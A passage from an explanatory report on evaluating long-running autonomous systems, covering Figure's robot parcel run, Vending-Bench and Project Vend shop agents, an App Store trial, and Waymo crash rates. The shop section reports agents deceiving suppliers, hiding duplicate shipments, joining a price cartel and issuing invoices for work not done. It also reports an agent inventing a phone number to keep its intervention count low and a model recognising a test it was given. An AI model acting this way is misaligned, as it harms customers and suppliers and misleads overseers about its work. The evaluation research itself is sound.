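PhAIL's human reference also needs careful interpretation, because it is a person using remote control, which is slow and awkward. The best models were about seven times slower than this person, but nearly 30 times slower than the human pace of about 2.7 seconds per item that Arkhangelskiy mentions, presumably for work by hand. Remote operators also differ greatly from one another. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), their success rates on a phone-packaging task ranged from 25 to 95 percent, with an average of 75 percent. A policy trained on the experience of 96 robots succeeded in 118 of 120 attempts. That is a strong result, but a much weaker policy would also have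 been "better than a human" if it had been compared with one of the least successful operators.

PhAIL's runs are also short, and its main scores leave out the time spent on resets and rescues. The scores measure how well a robot picks items while it is working, so a warehouse would still need a longer trial to learn how much of the day the robot spends working.

### Figure's 200-hour parcel run

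In May 2026 Figure, the company behind the BMW trial, livestreamed its Figure 03 humanoid robots handling packages on a conveyor belt. A robot had to find each package's barcode and put the package down with the barcode facing the belt. heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* reports that the robots handled 249,560 packages in 200 hours, or one every 2.9 seconds.

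Earlier counts fit that total. TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* reported more than 28,000 packages after 24 hours, and OODA Loop's *Figure AI’s humanoid robots sort 88,000 packages in 72 hours* reported 88,000 after 72 hours. Both counts imply about 1,200 packages an hour, close to the final average of 1,248. A total of about 149,000 has also circulated. At this pace, the robots would have passed that number after about five days, so it may be a count from partway through the run.

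The robots covered the 200 hours in turns. A battery lasts about four hours, and when a robot's battery ran low, another robot took over while the first went to a wireless charger. heise online reports three robots and TechRepublic four. If three shared the work equally, each would have spent about 67 hours at the belt. The run must have included roughly 50 handovers, and completing them all is an achievement. But it demonstrates continuous service by a team of robots, which is easier than continuous work by one.

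The company's chief executive, Brett Adcock, announced on X that there had been no failures. heise online repeats this and calls it 200 hours without a hardware problem, but also mentions that a robot dropped a package on the floor and that another package landed wrongly on the belt. Both can be true only if "failure" means a breakdown. At 99 percent accuracy, the robots would have mishandled about 2,500 packages, and at 99.99 percent about 25. If the company kept all the video, an evaluator could count the errors to find out which figure is closer.

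Figure also said that nobody controlled the robots remotely. According to Particle.news' *Figure AI Says Helix-02 Humanoids Pass 24-Hour Fully Autonomous Run*, the system resets itself when the control policy gets stuck. That is useful in a warehouse robot, but a run without human intervention may therefore include many resets. A buyer would want to know how many there were and how long they took.

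OODA Loop reported that the stream would continue until a robot physically broke down, but it ended before that happened, so the breakdown data are right-censored. With zero failures in 200 hours, the run can't provide an average time between breakdowns, only a statistical upper limit on how often such robots break down. Figure had planned an eight-hour run and extended it after a good start. The added hours still count, but companies seldom publicize long runs that go badly, so this one may not be typical.

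Figure also had a robot compete with an intern for a ten-hour shift. The intern handled 12,924 packages and the robot 12,732, a difference of 1.5 percent. The robot was much faster than the one in the company's earlier one-hour demonstration, which Rivière and Denain estimated worked at about a quarter of an average worker's speed and which had a claimed accuracy of 95 percent. However, one intern is a weak baseline, and the comparison measured speed but not errors.

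The 200-hour run is therefore good evidence that Figure's robots can keep a belt moving for eight days at close to human speed, on a simple task with small packages. It is much weaker evidence about accuracy and doesn't show how the robots would cope with a new site or a different mix of parcels. Figure has also taken the Figure 03 to BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where it sequences parts for assembly. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* describes this work as considerably more complex than the earlier sheet-metal job. A trial on a working production line could be more informative than the livestream if the company publishes the errors and interventions.

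### A scorecard for long deployments

He and colleagues argue that the statement "Our robot ran for 24 hours" is not enough evidence of long-term autonomy. They also want a log of each time a person rescued the robot, the causes of downtime, any recurring failures, and the value of the work. Their proposed scorecard has seven headings, and Figure's run supplies only part of what they ask for.

| Heading | What He and colleagues ask for | Reported for Figure's run |
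|---|---|---|
| Service value | Work successfully completed | 249,560 packages, with errors mentioned but not counted |
| Human burden | Number of interventions and minutes of help | No remote control, according to the company |
| Availability | Uptime, and downtime by cause | A belt in service for 200 hours |
| Recovery | Recovery time and share of faults that return | Automatic resets, without a count |
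| Memory | Errors caused by outdated stored information | Nothing, though it probably matters little here |
| Resources | Energy, wear and maintenance per unit of work | About four hours per battery |
| Oversight | Whether the robot asks for help when it should, and near misses that recur | Nothing |

He and colleagues also suggest a way to combine the measures. Leaving out useful work that a robot does without being asked, the score for a period is

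score = value of work − a × minutes of human help − b × minutes of downtime − c × repeated failures − d × wear and energy

The weights a, b, c and d can determine which robot scores higher. Suppose that in one shift Robot A sorts 8,000 parcels, with 60 minutes of help and 60 minutes of downtime, while Robot B sorts 7,000, with 10 minutes of help and 20 of downtime. Each parcel adds one point, and each minute of downtime subtracts ten. If each minute of help subtracts 20 points, B wins by 6,600 to 6,200. If it subtracts five, A wins by 7,100 to 6,750. He et al. therefore prefer to publish the separate measures, and to allow a single score only when the evaluator has fixed the weights in advance.

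The formula can also count the same loss twice, one of the faults that Knox and colleagues look for in rewards. A robot sorts nothing while it is out of service, so downtime already reduces the value of its work. The extra charge for downtime should cover only further losses, such as those from a blocked belt or a late truck.

A scorecard can encourage bad behavior. A robot that hands every difficult parcel to a human will make few errors, so the proposal counts minutes of human help against its score. A robot that refuses most work will rarely need rescuing, so the proposal also reports how much of the requested work the robot did.

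In a 72-hour trial outlined by He and colleagues, a mobile robot works in a mock apartment or office while testers add a new difficulty every 12 hours or so. For example, they move objects and block a route on the second day, and later let supplies run out, make a sensor noisy and give the robot overlapping tasks. The rules are public, but the timing of events stays secret so that developers can't prepare for it. A parcel robot could face a similar trial with new packaging, a worn gripper and a sudden rush of parcels.

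The proposal is sensible but will be expensive to carry out. Three days of testing per robot reveals a lot about minor errors but very little about problems that occur once a month. Simulation could supply more hours cheaply. HolidayFactory 1.0 includes seven simulated factory tasks in which nothing resets between jobs, and it records completed, failed, timed-out and unfinished jobs along with the motor energy used. So far, its job-level tests have used only scripted movements, and it hasn't compared control policies over long runs.

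## Testing AI agents that run a shop or a long project

A shop, like a parcel line, has no natural end, and its owner has to keep it solvent for as long as it trades. The work is more varied than sorting parcels, and includes choosing stock, bargaining with suppliers, setting prices and answering complaints. It may take months to find out whether a decision was good. Since 2025, researchers have given this job to AI agents, which in these tests are general-purpose language models that can write emails, search the web and spend money.

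### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, created Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine. In the current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's location in San Francisco. It finds suppliers, orders from them by email and stocks the machine. Sales depend on the price, weather, season and day of the week. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds.

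The run stops after one simulated year, and the score is the agent's bank balance on that day. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row. An agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days and go bankrupt soon afterward, so an agent has to trade to last the year.

GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard in September 2026 with an average of $15,515. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times as much. That figure is a calculation rather than a result from people who took the test.

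The score also leaves out the cost of running the model. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives this cost for three models. The last column below shows the final balance minus this cost and the initial $500.

| Model | Final balance | Cost of running the model | Gain after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 | $14,205 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 | $13,824 |
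| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 | $8,259 |

GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-6 Sol shrinks from $1,087 to $381. Andon Labs gives a margin of error of $1,074 for Astra's average alone, so it isn't clear which model runs the shop better.

### What the final balance leaves out

Under the agent's instructions, unrealized profits don't count. Suppose it spends $300 on drinks in the last week and sells a third of them for $200. Its score falls by $100, although a real owner would still have $400 worth of drinks to sell. The highest-scoring plan is to let the machine run nearly empty as the year ends, much as the simulated robot Hopper learned to throw itself forward just before its time ran out.

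The test stops at the end of the year, so an agent that drives a customer away by refusing a refund loses only the sales it would have made to that customer before then. Grok 4.7 refused most refunds and wrote a policy in its notes to hide duplicate shipments from suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about 21% less than the agent had actually been paying. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that a supplier had forgotten to charge for. In a version of the test where several agents compete at one location, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games.

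Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it invented the number. By this standard, GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it still had the highest balance. Agents evidently don't need to lie to do well, but someone who saw only the balances couldn't tell which agent was honest.

A model may also recognize a fixed, published test and recall how it works, as became obvious in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th in a vending-machine test, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model realized that it was being tested and recalled from the Vending-Bench paper that each product had a reference price and a set sensitivity to price changes. When a supplier closed or a customer complained, it suspected a trap. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and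 bargained weakly. Its suspicions were partly right, since the test's description does warn of dishonest suppliers and refund demands. But its score may be a poor measure of how it would treat a supplier it believed was real.

### Project Vend, phase one

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same job in a real shop. *Project Vend* covers about a month in spring 2025, when Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop consisting of a small fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout in the company's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and secretly acted as the wholesaler.

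Claudius lost money. Its steepest loss came after it bought a lot of tungsten cubes, a fad among the staff, and priced them below cost. When someone offered it $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It gave a 25 percent discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but resumed them within days. For a time it also told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

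On March 31, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after deciding that it had all been an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode. A test that recorded only the shop's accounts would have missed almost all of it.

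Claudius quickly found suppliers for unusual products and refused requests for harmful ones. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but that better tools and instructions could fix many of its failures.

### Project Vend, phase two

Andon Labs kept expanding the experiment. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than $14,000 in sales.

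Anthropic published the follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), that December. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0, and later on 4.5. It could see what it had paid for each item, browse suppliers' websites, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. It also worked with two other AI agents, a chief executive called Seymour Cash and a designer of custom clothing called Clothius. The business grew to two machines in San Francisco, one in New York and one in London, and weekly losses became rare.

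Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to a simple procedure that required Claudius to look up both the price and the delivery time before quoting either. This led to higher prices and longer waits, but the quotes were realistic.

The chief executive, Seymour Cash, was less useful. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80 percent and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up the full price. It denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers and approved about eight times as many. An evaluator who counted only discounts would have seen a large improvement, just as a robot can seem to need less help when its operators relabel some of that help. The executive was also unreliable at arithmetic. In one message it set a revenue target of $15,000, reported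 $2,649.20 so far, and gave the gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low.

Claudius was still easy to fool. It and Seymour Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal then tested a machine of their own. Futurism reports that the agent started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The reporters had also talked the agent into giving away its whole inventory, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

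Nobody can say how much of the recovery in the second phase came from better models, because the tools, instructions, colleagues and customers changed during the same months. Anthropic mentions that its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have raised profits even if nothing else had changed. Vending-Bench avoids this problem because every model faces the same simulated customers. But someone writing a simulator probably wouldn't have thought to include something like the onion contract.

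### Shops and businesses in 2026

Andon Labs next took a three-year lease on a real storefront in San Francisco and put a Claude-based agent called Luna in charge. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna fired an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a lateness policy but forgot it until someone reminded it. The shop was losing money in September. Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, adds that the staff were content, which the shop's accounts would not show.

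The company's café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona, shows how much a verdict can depend on when it is made. Two weeks after the opening, in May 2026, PYMNTS ran the headline *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). By November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in (Tuutti, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, 2026). Curiosity and publicity probably account for some of the early sales, so an evaluator would need to wait until they had worn off.

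Very short trials have the opposite fault, because they include the costs of starting a business but not the customers it might win later. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, three models each started five real businesses. Each business had $1,000 and ran for 77 hours, and all 15 lost money (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
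|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything, mainly because it spent little. A business that spent nothing would have beaten every entrant. Fable's funeral-program business took in $338, the most of the 15, but also lost the most, $503. Vending-Bench charges a daily fee that discourages idleness, but these businesses had no such cost. In a longer trial, the model that found customers might have ranked higher.

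Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an earlier trial that went worse. The company gave seven agents $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing. One of them, Qwen 3.8, had sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and Bottleneck Labs canceled the invoices. Qwen would have looked very successful if the agents had been scored on the amount they invoiced instead of the amount they received.

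### Open-world evaluations

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that trials like Project Vend should be a recognized method. An open-world evaluation gives an agent a long, messy, real task, and people then closely study what it did. The researchers use five dimensions to distinguish such trials from ordinary benchmarks, which are standardized tests with automatic scoring. The overall pattern matters more than any single dimension. The table applies the five dimensions to the vending tests and to a trial the group ran itself.

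| Dimension | Vending-Bench 2 | Project Vend | App Store trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Simulated customers and suppliers | Real customers and money | Apple's real review process |
| Complexity and duration | A simulated year | Months | Ten days |
| Number of tasks | One, repeated for an average | One | One |
| Human intervention | None | Restocking and rescues | Allowed for obstacles unrelated to the skill under test |
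| Method of evaluation | Final balance | Accounts and conversations | Detailed reading of the agent's logs |

In the App Store trial, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it published. The researchers cared less about its programming than about whether it could handle Apple's certificates, forms and privacy rules. The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, post a privacy policy and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later.

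The trial cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had replied. The researchers had set the agent to check every five minutes instead of the usual 30, or about 2,900 times in ten days. Partway through, without being asked, the agent handed the checks to helper agents and shortened its notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

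People stepped in five times. Four of these interventions were unavoidable because of Apple's rules or a software crash. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it couldn't find login details it already had.

The researchers also noticed later, from the logs, that the agent had invented a phone number when Apple's form asked for one. It could have asked for help, as it had with the login details. Kapoor and colleagues suspect the cause was their own instructions, which told the agent that avoidable requests for help would count against it. If so, the count of interventions looked better because the agent made up information instead of asking for it.

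Unlike a shop, this project had a clear end with an outside judgment, Apple's approval of the app. But approval was a crude measure of quality, since the published app has a sound switch that does nothing and its App Store picture has obvious formatting errors.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the method. Nobody can repeat a trial exactly, since the internet and the people involved keep changing. Two runs of the same agent may differ more than two different agents do, so the method can't rank models. Experts need a lot of time to judge the results, and they may still miss things in logs that can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). When people are allowed to help, it can also be hard to tell how much the agent contributed to a success.

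The biggest limitation for an operator is that one success is weak evidence of reliability. Someone deciding whether to let an agent run a shop needs to know how it does in an ordinary month, and by the usual statistical standard, one success in a single trial can't rule out a success rate as low as 5 percent. This matters less for the group's main purpose, which is early warning. If an agent can publish an app even occasionally, app stores should prepare for a flood of automated submissions. The group told Apple about its results four weeks before publishing them.

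### Gradable tasks and trainable tasks

Kapoor and colleagues also object to benchmarks more generally, arguing that once a task is defined exactly enough to serve as a benchmark, developers can also optimize a system for it. To grade a task automatically, someone has to fix the starting conditions, decide what the system may do and write a program that scores the result. Reinforcement learning requires the same things, with the score as the reward, and some software platforms already support both benchmarking and training. Developers can therefore train on the benchmark, or on tasks very like it, and the score may rise much faster than the ability it was meant to measure.

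Kalaitzidis (2026) argues in *The Evaluation Trap* that benchmarks test an open-ended ability by replacing it with a well-defined substitute. Developers then build systems that do well on the substitute, and researchers gradually come to treat it as the ability itself. For a shop, "keep this business healthy" becomes "have the most money on day 365."

An automatic grader makes training possible, but training also has to be affordable. GPT-6 Sol cost $104 per run on Vending-Bench 2, and each run simulates one year. At that price, doing as many runs as AlphaGo Zero played games in its first three days would cost about $510 million, though a developer would pay less than list price and could use shorter runs. Models also don't appear to have been trained heavily on this test, since Opus 5.5 made less money than Opus 5.

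Optimizing for a test can work. It worked for AlphaGo Zero because winning was what everyone wanted, but a shop's owner wants more than a good bank balance on one day.

If the argument holds, AI should improve fastest on tasks that a program can check. The best-known measurements come from the evaluation group METR, which times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half its attempts. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports one of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimates that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

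Progress on checkable tasks has been very fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check an answer. But METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, which is evidence against the strong claim that systems learn only to pass tests.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between the two kinds of task. This is compatible with METR's findings, because performance on both kinds can improve while the gap widens. If one ability doubled every four months and another every eight, after 16 months the first would be 16 times its original level and the second four times. All three also worked on the open-world paper, so their essay isn't independent support for it.

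*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) is a more direct check. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees, not even the two at the top of its general index of AI capabilities. This is good evidence of a gap in late 2026, at least for one employer's work. Finding out whether the gap is growing would require repeating the same tasks with later models.

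Measuring the gap over time will be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks. This would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting task design. A time horizon also requires tasks that someone can finish. Researchers could measure how long a skilled person takes to complete a tax return or a stock order, but they can't do the same for keeping a shop in business, because that work has no end point.

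## Estimating the rate of rare accidents: driverless cars

A driverless car can go millions of miles without seriously injuring anyone, so an evaluator has to estimate how often accidents will happen from only a few.

The crash count alone is misleading when a fleet is growing. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that crashes involving Waymo's driverless taxis in the city tripled while the rate per mile fell. Waymo was driving many more miles there. The evaluator has to divide the number of crashes by the exposure, here the miles driven.

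### Limits on a rate from few events

Suppose crashes happen independently of one another, at a constant rate of λ per mile. The number of crashes in n miles then follows a Poisson distribution with an average of λn:

P(k crashes) = e^(−λn) × (λn)^k / k!

If the true rate is 0.2 serious crashes per million miles, a fleet that drives 10 million miles will have two on average. But it has a 14 percent chance of having none and a 14 percent chance of having four or more, so two equally safe fleets can easily have very different records.

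When a fleet has had no crashes, the formula reduces to e^(−λn). To find an upper limit on the rate, the evaluator asks which rate would give a clean record only a 5 percent chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

If a fleet drives n miles without a serious crash, the upper limit on its crash rate is about 3/n per mile, with 95 percent confidence. After 30 million miles without a serious crash, the evaluator can rule out rates above 0.1 per million miles. The true rate could be much lower, but the evaluator can't tell from this record. One crash raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

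### The 275 million miles of Kalra and Paddock

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, used this reasoning to work out how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. In 2013, crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives

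n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The calculation uses deaths. Fatal crashes are rarer because some kill several people, so a test based on them would need somewhat more miles.

This is also a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, during which about 96 people would die. If the cars were 20 percent safer than human drivers, they would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone couldn't establish the cars' safety before they went on sale.

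Fleets have since become much larger. Waymo's cars drove about 51 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace would drive 275 million in 16 months. The 11 billion miles figure also assumes that the cars are only slightly safer than human drivers. If they instead caused 80 percent fewer deaths, they would have about an 87 percent chance of causing two or fewer deaths in 580 million miles, which would be enough to show that they are safer than human drivers.

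The human death rate also changes, falling from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, then rising to about 1.2 in 2024. Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars haven't driven far enough. As indirect evidence, it cites a simulation of fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver.

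### Waymo's serious crashes

For now, the most severe outcome with enough data to estimate a rate is a crash that seriously injures or kills someone. Through March 2026, Waymo reported 220.6 million miles without a human driver and 0.01 such crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 0.23. Through June, the total was 271.3 million miles, Waymo's rate was still 0.01, and the benchmark was 0.21.

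The published percentages imply that both releases contain the same three serious crashes, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 50 by March and 58 by June. With only three events, the 95 percent confidence interval for the expected number of crashes runs from 0.6 to 8.8. But even 8.8 is 85 percent below 58, so the evidence of a lower serious-crash rate across the five cities together is strong.

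The evidence is less consistent for individual cities. The table lists the three where Waymo had no serious crashes. The expected number of serious crashes is the miles driven multiplied by the human benchmark rate, and the last column gives the chance that drivers at that rate would also have had none over the same distance.

| City and period | Miles (millions) | Expected crashes | Chance of none |
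|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, through March | 51.8 | 7.8 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| Los Angeles, through June | 67.1 | 10.1 | under 1 in 10,000 |
| Austin, through March | 15.8 | 2.7 | 7% |
| Austin, through June | 21.1 | 3.6 | 3% |
| Atlanta, through March | 5.4 | 1.2 | 29% |
| Atlanta, through June | 8.6 | 1.9 | 15% |

Waymo lists a reduction of 100 percent for all three cities, but the strength of the evidence varies widely. In Los Angeles, the June data put the upper limit on the rate at 3/67.1, or 0.045 per million miles, well below the benchmark of 0.15. In Atlanta, the limit is 0.35, above the benchmark of 0.22, so an evaluator couldn't rule out from that city's record alone that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers there. The good results elsewhere make that unlikely, provided the cars drive about as well in Atlanta as in the other cities.

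### Which crashes to count

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes of their automated vehicles. Until the rules changed in 2025, the reports covered almost any physical contact, including scrapes that few people would report to the police. In 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions (excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists), every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile an hour.

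Waymo therefore focuses on outcomes that both sets of records identify fairly well, such as injuries and airbag deployments. It counts crashes with these outcomes regardless of who was at fault. To match police data, it leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. For example, if a cyclist swerves around a car and falls without touching it, the crash isn't counted, whether the car is a Waymo or has a human driver.

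Counting crashes rather than crashed vehicles can also distort the comparison. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A driverless fleet's record counts its own crashed vehicles, so it should be compared with the 3.3 figure. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would appear to crash about 1.8 times as often as they do if it were compared with the 1.9 figure.

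### Crashes that people never report

Federal researchers estimate that about 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Waymo allows for this by dividing the recorded injury crash rate for human drivers by 0.68. With the correction, the June benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 82 percent lower. Without it, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would be 74 percent lower.

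The 32 percent figure is a national estimate, so it may be wrong for a particular city. Waymo does not correct for underreporting of crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags. If people fail to report some of those crashes too, the published comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

### Streets, drivers and empty cars

A city's average crash rate would be a poor benchmark for a taxi that spends most of its time downtown. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) matched the human data to Waymo's vehicle type, road types and operating areas. Waymo's current benchmarks also give more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The benchmarks can't be adjusted for time of day, because the human mileage figures are yearly averages. Driving late at night is generally riskier, so the benchmark crash rate is too low for a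 taxi fleet that does a lot of it.

The benchmark includes all drivers, even drunk and distracted ones. This is the right comparison for estimating what happens when Waymo's cars replace ordinary driving, but a passenger with a sober, careful driver might want a stricter one. Suppose drunk drivers account for 2 percent of miles and crash ten times as often as everyone else. Removing them would lower the average crash rate by 15 percent, far too little to close an 82 percent gap. Nobody has good figures for how many miles drunk drivers cover, or for the crash rates of human taxi drivers across all these outcomes.

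Insurance claims allow a comparison with people driving newer cars, which have better safety equipment. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found that Waymo's cars, over 25.3 million miles, had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than people driving recent models. Newer safety equipment therefore explains little of the difference.

Empty cars are a bigger complication because they have nobody inside to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo now drives nearly half of its miles in the state without a passenger. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares crashes from 2021 to 2024. Someone was injured in 66 percent of those with human drivers and 28 percent of those with driverless cars, but the driverless figure was 44 percent when the car had a passenger. Empty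 cars thus account for about 42 percent of the gap in how often a crash causes injury.

That doesn't mean they account for 42 percent of the gap in crashes per mile. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's rate of crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle is also 82 percent below the benchmark.

An evaluator could also count only the miles driven with a passenger. If half of Waymo's miles everywhere were empty, its injury rate would double to about 1.3 per million passenger-carrying miles, still 64 percent below the human benchmark. This calculation is harsh on Waymo, since human taxi drivers also drive many miles without a passenger. But it addresses a real concern, because a service that adds empty miles to the road also adds some crashes.

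### The IIHS study

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by auto insurers, published its own comparison, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Its main result was 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people typically report to the police.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's method adds the injury crashes that people fail to report, whereas Teoh and colleagues removed driverless crashes that a person wouldn't have reported. They read the descriptions of 736 crashes from all companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the cars' expensive sensors and company names. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars without a driver.

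Their data show how much depends on this judgment. Human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles in the same areas.

| Waymo's driverless crashes included | Number | Per million miles | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every crash in the cleaned federal data | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Police would "yes" or "maybe" have heard | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

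The first row isn't a fair comparison, because it counts every scrape of a Waymo but only those human crashes that reached the police. The choice between the other two rows is less obvious. Including the "maybe" cases is cautious, and the judgments themselves have some support, since the federal reports mentioned police involvement in 68 percent of the "yes" cases, 42 percent of the "maybe" cases and 16 percent of the rest.

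### Why the two sets of figures differ

The 68 percent covers crashes of every severity that people would report, including many in which another driver ran into the back of a Waymo. A careful car can do only so much about those. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles rear-ended them only 40 percent less often. For injury crashes, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 81 percent, almost the same as Waymo's 82 percent. (Seven crashes had unknown injuries. If someone was hurt in all of them, the reduction would be 72 percent.)

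The differences between cities are harder to reconcile.

| City | Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study | IIHS, police-reportable crashes | Waymo, injury crashes through June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 76% lower | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 35% lower | 90% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 71% lower | 65% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3% higher | 84% lower |

Waymo had driven too few miles in Austin to show whether its cars crash more or less often than human drivers. Over the 555,000 miles it drove there, human drivers would be expected to have 1.9 crashes, and Waymo had two. Its true crash rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost 90 percent lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high.

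San Francisco has enough crashes for a comparison, so the reason is probably the benchmark. The IIHS study put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, but it used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places where Waymo didn't operate. Waymo's benchmark for the streets its cars use is 6.71. Without the correction for unreported crashes it is about 4.6, which is still 3.6 times the IIHS figure. By the same calculation, both rates are 1.33 in Phoenix, and they are 1.69 and 1.73 in Los Angeles.

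The years covered also differ, but the close agreement in the other two cities suggests that the choice of streets causes most of the disagreement in San Francisco. Matching the streets is better in principle, because dense city centers have more crashes per mile, but it makes the result depend heavily on Waymo's weighting. Waymo publishes the crash and mileage data for each small area, so other researchers can check the weighting.

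Both analyses use Waymo's own mileage figures. But an outside group also found a large reduction using a cruder benchmark and a different way of counting, so Waymo's result is unlikely to be just a product of its method.

### Companies that publish no mileage

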